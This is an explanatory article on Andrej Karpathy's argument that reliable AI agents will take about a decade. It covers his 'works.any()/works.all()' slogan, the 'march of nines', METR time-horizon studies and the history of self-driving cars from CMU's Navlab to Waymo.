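# Karpathy's demo-to-product gap: what self-driving cars suggest about AI agent timelines

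## What Karpathy argued, and when

The demo-to-product gap is the time and work needed to turn a convincing demonstration of a technology into a product reliable enough for its intended use. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy based a forecast on this gap for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many people in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy replied that this would be the decade of agents, and much of his caution came from self-driving cars.

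By his own account, Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and did research there from 2015 to 2017. He then directed AI at Tesla until 2022, leading the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left the next year to make educational videos about AI.

### The slogan

Karpathy's shortest version of the idea is in programmer's shorthand: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". Suppose an agent tries to book ten flights and gets nine right. A programmer could store the outcomes as a list of ten true-or-false values called "works". The expression works.any() is true if at least one value is true, while works.all() is true only if every value is true. Here works.any() is true, but the one bad booking makes works.all() false. Because works.any() would be true even if the agent had got only one booking right, a successful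 demo proves little about how reliably the agent works.

Taken literally, the second half of the slogan requires perfection, which no product on sale achieves. Karpathy's later remarks make clear that he meant something closer to "nearly all". The slogan also doesn't specify who chooses the cases. A demo can succeed in every case its makers try if they try only a few easy ones, whereas a product has to handle whatever its users bring to it.

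### From a 2023 talk to the Y Combinator slide

Karpathy was comparing agents with self-driving cars about two years before the slogan appeared. In a talk to people building agents, he recalled World of Bits, a 2016 OpenAI project. He and his colleagues had tried to train agents to order flights and food with a mouse and keyboard on very simple web pages, but the project failed. Their only method was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. He now thought they should have forgotten about agents and built language models first.

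Agents had since come back into fashion, and Karpathy warned his audience that anyone building them should be ready to keep at it for ten years. He said that getting a car to drive itself around the block for a demo is easy, but turning that into a product takes a decade, and that virtual reality had gone the same way. The fullest account of this warning is in *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest view of agents"), from the Chinese AI blog AI寒武纪.

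The talk was already three years old when that article circulated on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in mid-2026 as Karpathy's newest thinking. A summary page, *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*, covers a re-upload of the talk, and the uploader credits two Twitter posts. Their ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, date both to 24 June 2023. Wallstreetcn had itself covered the talk on 5 July that year in *OpenAI Co-founder* (2023), but the headline dismissed self-driving and virtual reality as "diversions" and so missed the point of the comparison.

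The forecast's date affects how much readers can rely on it. Karpathy estimated ten years in mid-2023, which would end in 2033, and again in late 2025, which would end in 2035. His estimate stayed the same even though the first coding agents he found worth using every day came out in between. The figure looks more like a round number for "a long time" than a calculated one.

The slogan dates from 17 June 2025, when Karpathy gave his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* at AI Startup School, an event that the start-up investor Y Combinator holds for students. It was almost certainly text on a slide, and he seems never to have said it aloud. A machine transcript of the whole talk does not contain it, but *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), a set of annotated slides, quotes it under the heading "The Demo-Product Gap".

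Karpathy said that a friend at Waymo once took him on a faultless half-hour drive around Palo Alto. He came away thinking self-driving was imminent, but twelve years later people were still working on it. He thought software was tricky in the same way, so talk of a "year of agents" worried him.

He advised the audience to build fewer flashy demos of autonomous agents and more products with partial autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person checks or directs it. His example was the code editor Cursor, whose user can accept a suggested completion, have the AI change a selected passage or a whole file, or let it work freely across the entire code base. Karpathy called this range the autonomy slider, and he expected the industry to move from the least autonomy to the most over roughly the next decade. His advice implied that useful products could already be built in June 2025,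 since a tool that often fails can still be worth paying for if a person catches its errors.

In the talk, Karpathy also described a demo-to-product gap of his own. His app MenuGen generates pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu from a photograph of the menu. He made it by "vibe coding", his name for telling an AI what you want and going along with the code it writes. He had a demo running on his laptop within a few hours. Turning it into a real product took another week of adding logins and payments, setting up a domain name and deploying the app, mostly by clicking through other companies' web pages. This work had nothing to do with success rates, so the slogan leaves out this part of the gap.

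### The October 2025 interview

Karpathy made the argument most fully four months later, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview of nearly two and a half hours published on 17 October 2025. The host, Patel, began by asking why this would be the decade of agents and not the year.

Karpathy was thinking of an agent as something like an employee or intern you would hire to work with you, and he said current agents "just don't work" by that standard. In his view, they were not intelligent enough, and they were weak at multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) and computer use (operating ordinary software through its screens and buttons). They also lacked continual learning, so you could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about a decade to work through all of these problems.

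Karpathy later returned to continual learning. A language model starts every session from the same fixed state. Anything it learns during a session is held only in its context window, the text it can process at that moment, and is then lost. He suggested that people move the day's events into lasting memory while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent. In his June talk he had compared them to a colleague with amnesia, who never gets to know the organisation however long they work there. He had also raised the problem in the 2023 talk, where he urged builders to find a counterpart to the hippocampus, the part of the brain that records memories.

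A day after the interview came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote a blog post with the same title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), in which he said that Karpathy was using a different definition of agents from the one he preferred. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, agreed that agents which replace a person and learn continually were not coming that year. But he thought coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop had already arrived. Karpathy would probably not have objected, since he told Patel that he used Claude and Codex, the agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and found them extremely impressive. The disagreement between "year" and "decade" is therefore partly about what counts as an agent. Checking Karpathy's forecast means holding agents to the intern standard, which is much harder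 to meet.

Patel then asked why he had said ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy's estimate came from intuition rather than a model. He had spent about 15 years in the field watching predictions succeed and fail, and had more than once seen researchers try to build complete agents too early, including with World of Bits. He thought the remaining problems were hard but tractable, and when he averaged all this out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

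Karpathy made the argument from reliability more than an hour and a half later, when Patel asked why self-driving had taken so long. He replied that some kinds of work have a very large demo-to-product gap, especially where the consequences of failure are too serious. He called progress on such work a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. He added that this had reinforced his timelines, which probably means that he had already reached them by feel and that the lesson from cars made him more confident in them.

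Fixing an agent's missing abilities may not make it reliable. A lab might solve continual learning next year and still have an agent that makes a serious mistake in one job out of a hundred. Few people would call an agent an intern if it forgot everything overnight, even if it became very dependable at short coding tasks. The two problems probably overlap somewhat in practice, because an agent that cannot remember a correction will keep making the same error.

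Karpathy also had a narrower reason for long timelines. Many of the fastest forecasts assume that AI systems will soon speed up AI research. But Karpathy had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like chatbot, and coding agents had been no net help with it. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight graphics processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel inferred that if agents are bad at code nobody has written before, they can't do much for research that consists of writing such code. Karpathy agreed that this was part of why his timelines were longer. He has since changed his view of coding agents.

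Ten years sounded slow to many people in the technology industry. Fortune (2025) compared it with a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would surpass humans in any specialty by 2030. Elon Musk expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can, that year or the next. Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but wrote on X that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

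By this point, the decade had referred to several different things. In 2023 it was the time to turn agent demos into products, in June 2025 the time to move the autonomy slider all the way across, and after the interview the time to AGI. Karpathy seems to regard these as roughly the same goal. The easiest version to test is an agent that can do the work of an employee or intern.

### The argument in steps

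Karpathy never set out the case from reliability as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A demo shows only that some case works, and its makers may have picked the case.
2. A product has to work in nearly all the cases that its users bring to it.
3. Each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before.
4. Self-driving, where faultless demos came many years before widespread use, shows how long that work can take.
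5. Agents that do consequential work face the same demand for reliability.
6. So agents that one could use like an employee or an intern will take about a decade.

Karpathy qualified several of these claims. He limited the demand for near-perfect reliability to work where failure has serious consequences, and told Patel that many industries, tasks and jobs may not be like that. He exempted a lot of vibe coding. But he argued that software a company runs for its customers does need that reliability, because a single mistake can open a security hole and leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

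This limit is in tension with Karpathy's own definition of an agent as something like an intern. Employers do not expect interns to be right 99.99% of the time. They give interns work where mistakes do little harm, or they have someone check it. An agent could meet that standard while being much less reliable than a driverless car needs to be, in which case the comparison with cars would overstate the wait. Karpathy's argument is strongest for agents that act on important matters with nobody checking.

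According to AI寒武纪, Karpathy in 2023 put the time from demo to product at a decade. By October 2025 he no longer wanted to say that self-driving "took a decade", because it wasn't finished. He would count it as finished when it was so widespread that people didn't need to bother getting a licence. On that view, the history of self-driving shows that getting from demo to product can take a very long time, but it doesn't support a figure of ten years.

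In comparing cars with agents, Karpathy granted Patel that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and that software should therefore spread faster than cars. He was less willing to accept that language models already supply the general understanding that driving teams had to build from scratch.

He put no such limits on the claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. He gave no figures for it, and he was unsure whether his five years at Tesla had brought two nines or three. He also did not say how many nines an intern-like agent would need. Without the time per nine and the number of nines needed, the first five steps support only a weaker conclusion, that dependable agents will arrive later than their demos suggest. The ten years in the last step come from the intuition he described at the start of the interview.

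## How reliability is counted, and what each further nine costs

Researchers test AI systems with scores that closely match Karpathy's any() and all(). If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that every try succeeds is p^k. If the agent succeeds half the time, a developer who records five tries has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show as a demo, but the agent has only a 3% chance of succeeding on all five.

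Benchmarks report averages of these chances over many tasks. The pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of k tries works. It suits programming problems, where a computer can test every attempt and keep one that passes. The stricter pass^k requires all k tries to work. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, which simulates customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right for one customer after another.

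The success rates of the steps in a long task also multiply. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of jobs. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. To finish 99% of jobs, or two nines, it would need about 99.95% per step, which is more than three nines.

All this assumes that failures are independent, but real ones usually aren't. An agent that misunderstands a tool will probably misuse it on every try. An early mistake can spoil later steps, though an agent that notices the mistake may be able to repair it.

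METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has run agents several times on the same tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, as in the example above. But its chance of five successes in five tries is then about 34%, and its chance of at least one is about 66%, compared with 3% and 97% in that example.

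So the simple formulas exaggerate the distance between any() and all(). They also don't show that an agent may always get some tasks right. A product's makers could offer only those tasks if they could identify them, but a few successful runs aren't enough to do that. METR normally launches six runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 61% would pass all six about one time in twenty.

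### Whether each nine takes the same work

Karpathy's march of nines implies that a fixed amount of work always removes the same share of the remaining failures. He recalled two or three nines of progress at Tesla, which works out to 30 or 20 months each. He didn't say what he was counting, and driving 99.9% of miles without a failure is a very different standard from completing 99.9% of journeys without one.

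Even if Karpathy is right about how much work each nine takes, the time per nine can change. A company that doubles its engineers or its computing power may finish the same work in fewer months, and money has been going into agents much faster than it went into self-driving cars.

Each further nine may also take more work than the last. Karpathy told Patel that a product in contact with reality runs into "different pockets of behavior that need patching". Suppose engineers have to patch each pocket separately, and the tenth most common is a hundred times rarer than the most common, the hundredth ten thousand times rarer, and so on. Each further nine then takes about ten times as many patches as the last. Rare failures are also harder to find. Engineers need about a thousand trials to find ten failures when one trial in 100 fails, and about a hundred thousand when one in 10,000 does.

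On the other hand, a better underlying model can remove thousands of causes of failure at once, without anyone having to list them. METR's data provide a rough way to start investigating which effect is larger for agents.

### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

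Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. An agent's 50% horizon, H, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be its half-life. Its chance of success on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/H), so doubling the length of a task would square the chance.

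On this model, an agent with a horizon of 10 hours succeeds 90% of the time on tasks that take up to about an hour and a half. The limit falls to about 9 minutes for 99% success and to under a minute for 99.9%.

In this model, adding a nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which for tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord estimated that each further nine would take about two years. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or 197 days over the whole record. Multiplying these by 3.3 gives 14 and 21 months per nine, though neither METR nor Ord made this rough calculation.

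Later work has undermined the half-life model. Hamilton (2026, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a more flexible formula from survival analysis. In the notation above, the probability of success is 2^(−(t/H)^κ). This is Ord's model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

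Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction in February 2026. He took 0.6 as typical and noted that it had changed little as models improved. The correction is bad news for nines. With κ at 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, and each further nine takes 5.5 doublings. The same rough calculation then gives:

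| Curve | Horizon doubles every 131 days | Horizon doubles every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life | 14 months per nine | 21 months per nine |
| Hamilton's curve, κ = 0.6 | 24 months per nine | 36 months per nine |

An agent that now succeeds at a job 90% of the time would need three and a half to nine years to reach 99.99%. Karpathy's 20 to 30 months per nine falls within the range in the table, but this may be a coincidence because he doesn't state a unit for his nines.

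These figures deserve little trust at high success rates. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well and are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success. But Ord notes that at 99%, METR's curve gives a horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that if failures are as rare as one in 10,000, telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228.

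Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve cannot show that risk falls during a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easier kind, so the average risk appears to fall even if it stays constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs. If the risk per minute is constant, four successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, on average. In Zhao's own tests, no model showed a falling risk, and for five leading models in METR's older data the risk seemed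 to rise. An agent's mistakes may be compounding, or tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The tests also rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

This dispute matters little to a customer with a new task, because the average success rate for tasks of that length is the same whichever explanation is right. It matters more to developers. If an agent fails mostly on particular tasks, they should find out what those tasks have in common, but if it makes errors at a steady rate on every task, they should improve error-checking throughout.

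Even a steady doubling time wouldn't show that each nine takes the same work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

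### What agents managed in 2026

The best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) said its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a November METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

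The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at nearly the same rate as each other. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet tested it at the high reliability levels that matter most to Karpathy's argument.

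Agents' results on real work are worse than their benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives data on how its own researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's report on the data, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A single success rate for agents would hide most of this variation.

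The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers put the central estimate for OpenAI at about 12 minutes. Some of the failed tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum.

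The 12-minute figure also fits badly with a half-life, under which an agent that succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks should complete only 11% of two-hour tasks and 1% of four-hour ones. Both are far below the 46% that OpenAI reported. The 12-minute and OpenAI figures may not cover quite the same agents or work. If they do, agents fail at short tasks much more often than their record on long ones would suggest, which makes each further nine hard to reach.

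*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, argues for measuring reliability separately from capability. It borrows four dimensions from safety-critical engineering. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions, and pass^k is one measure of it. Robustness is how well the agent copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how bad its failures are. The paper concludes that gains in capability do not automatically make agents more reliable.

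Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team on agent evaluation, described the team's aim in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) as understanding what matters for deployment beyond capability. Counting nines leaves out most of this. For example, an agent that is right 95% of the time and flags the doubtful cases could be safer to rely on than one that is right 99% of the time and gives no warning.

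### How many nines a product needs

In practice, a product is reliable enough when its users can tolerate its error rate. Suppose a job done well is worth $50 and a job done badly costs $5,000. Leaving an agent to work unchecked pays only if the agent fails on less than about 1% of jobs. If a failure costs $500,000, the limit is about one in 10,000. Each tenfold rise in the cost of failure requires roughly one more nine.

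In the interview, Patel raised a common objection to comparing agents with cars: a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without a mistake would be much harder to release. (The two figures don't quite match, since 400,000 miles in seven years is about 57,000 miles a year, several times what a typical American drives.) One mistake every 400,000 miles is between five and six nines of reliability per mile, or between four and five per ten-mile trip.

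Karpathy holds production code to the same standard as driving, and he called the harm from a software failure "almost unbounded". When Patel imagined an agent breaking an important system once every seven years, Karpathy replied that this would be "very easy to do". Patel then pointed out that an agent writing code all day would do seven years' worth of work much sooner than a person. Karpathy thought general software engineering was in some ways harder than driving, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

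That is persuasive for code that goes live without review, but much code is checked first. If a $10 check catches every bad result before it does harm, the agent in the $50 example is worth using whenever it succeeds more than 20% of the time, ignoring the cost of running it. A check also lets the agent try again after a failure, so pass@k becomes the relevant score. Without a check, extra tries are much less useful because nobody knows which answer is right.

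A low success rate can be enough in mathematics. A booking agent that succeeded one time in ten would be worthless, but a model that solved one in ten of the open problems it tried would be very valuable, because failing to solve a problem does no harm and one important proof can justify many failed attempts.

Results still have to be checked. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, but experts have to read any other kind, and a wrong proof can look convincing. Automatic checks also help developers train models, because a program can reward correct answers without a person reading them. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent speed-up in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to verify.

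## How long self-driving took, and whether the same causes hold back agents

The history of self-driving cars supports Karpathy's point that a faultless ride came many years before a widespread service. It is less clear how long the wait was and how much of it came from problems that agents share.

### From a park path to Palo Alto

Karpathy told Patel that demos of self-driving go back to 1986, when a truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University. The truck, Navlab, was a Chevrolet van with room for computers and researchers. *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1987) describes how it followed a narrow, winding path through a park beside the campus. If something blocked the way, the van steered around it or stopped and waited. It made dozens of runs without leaving the path or hitting anything. But it moved at 10 centimetres a second, less than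 a tenth of walking pace, and at a fork its vision software treated whichever branch looked bigger as the road.

Nine years later, CMU researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the country in a later Navlab. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98%. The researchers took the wheel when low sun, shadows or new asphalt without lane markings confused the software. They also worked the throttle and brake for the whole trip, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* (2025) notes, so the 98% refers only to steering.

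In 2015 a car from the parts supplier Delphi did 99% of its own driving from San Francisco to New York, compared with 98% for a van in 1995. These figures understate the progress because passengers controlled the van's speed, so the car was doing a harder task. Taken at face value, they would show a gain of about a quarter of a nine in twenty years, which would make Karpathy's march of nines look hopeless. Success rates for agents can also understate progress when the tasks get harder from one year to the next.

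Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Karpathy's ride around Palo Alto covered highways and streets, and nobody had to intervene. He dated it to 2013 in his June 2025 talk, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). In the October interview he said "2014 or something like that", but also placed it around the time he joined Tesla, in 2017. 2013 or 2014 is more likely, since he named both years and described the ride as a decade old.

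The ride was a much better demo than CMU's because the car did all the driving on ordinary roads, but it was only one ride. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles. If the ride covered about 15 miles, a car that matched that figure would make one mistake in roughly 27,000 such rides.

### Karpathy's years at Tesla

When Karpathy joined Tesla in 2017, much of Autopilot was hand-written code. Neural networks gradually took over its functions, according to Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, a machine-made summary of his June talk. So his team was replacing core parts of the system while trying to make it more reliable.

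Karpathy's employer, Tesla, expected much faster progress. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that within a year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive so reliably that "no one needs to pay attention". More than three years later, after Karpathy had left Tesla, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at "solidly zero" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*.

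Tesla launched a robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could press a kill switch. Electrek estimated that Tesla's software went a few hundred miles between critical interventions and needed to reach tens of thousands, or about two more nines of reliability. Karpathy recalled that during his time at Tesla, the company gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, two more would take three to five years.

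### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is much further along. In early September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities by Compton's count (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

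Waymo doesn't publish the size of each city's fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The estimates for the ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars. In June 2025, Electrek put Waymo's whole fleet at over 1,000.

Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

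The best-known evidence on safety comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places.

People disagree about whether self-driving has progressed quickly or slowly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Karpathy's remark that self-driving only "kind of feels real". He thinks Waymo already "works great" and is growing exponentially, though most people haven't noticed yet. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, so ridership was doubling about every six months.

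Growth since then looks slower. At the earlier pace, Waymo would have reached about 1.75 million rides a week by September 2026. If its cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, the fleet estimates imply roughly 600,000. Even the four million trips a month that Herger tentatively suggests in the title would be about 930,000 a week. Mowshowitz put all US taxi and ride-hailing trips at around 100 million a week and all car trips at about 2 billion, so Waymo still provides less than 1% of taxi and ride-hailing trips and a tiny share of all car trips.

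### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of the demo-to-product gap in self-driving depends on what counts as the demo and what counts as the product. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and expanded to more than ten cities during 2026.

| Demo | Years to public driverless rides near Phoenix (2020) | Years to ten US cities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CMU's van in the park, 1986 | 34 | 40 |
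| CMU's cross-country drive, 1995 | 25 | 31 |
| Karpathy's ride, 2013 | 7 | 13 |

The gaps in the last row fall to 6 and 12 years if the ride took place in 2014, or to 3 and 9 if it was in 2017. Karpathy would consider self-driving finished when people no longer bother to get a driving licence. That is still far off, so by his measure every gap is still growing.

The last row is the fairest comparison for today's agents. A van that crawls along one path and can't handle a fork is closer to World of Bits, Karpathy's failed web agent of 2016, than to an agent that completes real jobs. That leaves a range of about 6 to 13 years, which includes Karpathy's decade. But this is the record of the company that got furthest, and most companies that gave a good demo never delivered a product. Brooks took three driverless rides in one evening in San Francisco in May 2022 with Cruise, a General Motors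 company, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down.

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023 (Christiano, 2023, *Self-driving car bets*). He thought the probability was 60%, and he went on to make about a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him. At the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

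Christiano decided he should have said 30 to 40%, though he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. When asked in the comments for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, or early 2026. Waymo already had 11 cities before its September launches, so his forecast was off by months. The original bet's condition took about ten years to meet instead of seven, which is a real miss but a much smaller one than Musk's.

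He also disputed the common explanation that the field as a whole had been wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside. But he thought it was a mistake to conclude from one example that reliability will hold back AI everywhere, because few jobs depend so heavily on never making a mistake in a rare situation.

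### Which causes of delay apply to agents

Patel argued that much of the time spent on self-driving went into developing robust perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a person in the road waving cars to one side. He argued that language models, and related models that also take in images, now supply these "for free". On this view, deploying agents in a new field would be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

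Karpathy wasn't sure how much ability language models provide without further work. He agreed that they bring more general intelligence than a driving system, and even thought a special-purpose system might be harder to build, because it doesn't emerge from building something more general. But he said the models are still fallible and have many gaps, and he didn't believe they generalise automatically.

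The history partly supports Patel. Google's team began work in 2009, before neural networks were very good at vision. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described the networks that arrived around 2012 and 2013 as a big boost. Agent builders don't have to wait for a similar breakthrough before they start. But Karpathy's faultless ride came at about the time of this boost or soon after, and the public still waited years for a service. Basic perception therefore can't explain most of the gap after the demo. The difficulty of handling rare situations probably explains more of it, and Karpathy thinks language models still fall short there.

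Patel's comparison with new cities has held up well for cars. In June 2025 Waymo was operating in three states, and fifteen months later it could open three cities at once. Driving in Tampa is nearly the same job as driving in San Diego, but keeping a company's accounts has less in common with fixing its software, so an agent's success in one field may not carry over to the next as easily.

A clearer difference between cars and agents is how fast they must react. A car has to react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which limits the size of its models. Patel guessed that these models had tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whereas language models have billions. One reader of Christiano's post worked out that Tesla's chip used less than 1% of the car's range. Ten times the computing power would use about 6% and add a lot to the price,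 but the reader thought it might add "an extra 9 or two of reliability".

Karpathy called Patel's point about latency "roughly right", adding only that agents doing office work for huge numbers of people will also face limits on speed, because computing power is scarce. Even so, the comparison with cars doesn't hold for most work. An agent can run on a large model in a data centre, spend an hour on a problem and test its answer before anyone relies on it. Christiano made the same point about human programmers, who can write tests and think their code over, while drivers have to make one snap judgment after another.

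Cost probably held self-driving cars back a great deal. In the interview, Karpathy said that Waymo had so few cars because they weren't economical, and that making them so would be "a slog". A shortage of vehicles can't be the reason, because in 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, many times the number of cars it runs today. Either it wasn't ready to use them or it would have lost money on them. Waymo still has to pay for a lot of driving that earns nothing, since nearly half of its miles are driven without passengers.

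Patel objected that one more copy of a model costs far less than one more car, and Karpathy conceded the point. If Waymo's cars were reliable enough for paying passengers near Phoenix in 2020, some of the next six years went into buying cars, building depots and finding customers. An agent that reached the same stage could spread much faster, so the 7 years in the table are a better guide for agents than the 13, though even the 7 may include some delay unrelated to reliability.

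Karpathy raised law, insurance and public reaction, and wondered what the agent equivalent of "people putting a cone on a Waymo" would be. Protesters in San Francisco had found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Waymo also needed approval from California's regulator to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and in 2023 the regulator postponed its vote. A company that wants an agent to work on its own code needs no such permission and doesn't have to run the agent in public, where people who object could obstruct it. The comparison is closer where the law requires a licensed professional to sign off the work, as in medicine or auditing. In those fields, an agent could be reliable enough to work alone years before the law allows it.

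Karpathy's last parallel was with hidden human operators. He said Waymo hadn't removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He suspected the cars avoid parts of the city with a poor phone signal, though he admitted he knew nothing about Waymo's system and was "just making stuff up". Waymo does employ remote staff, in a system it calls fleet response. When a car is unsure which lane to take, for example, it can ask a person, who may choose a lane or draw a path for it. The car normally drives itself and decides when to ask for help.

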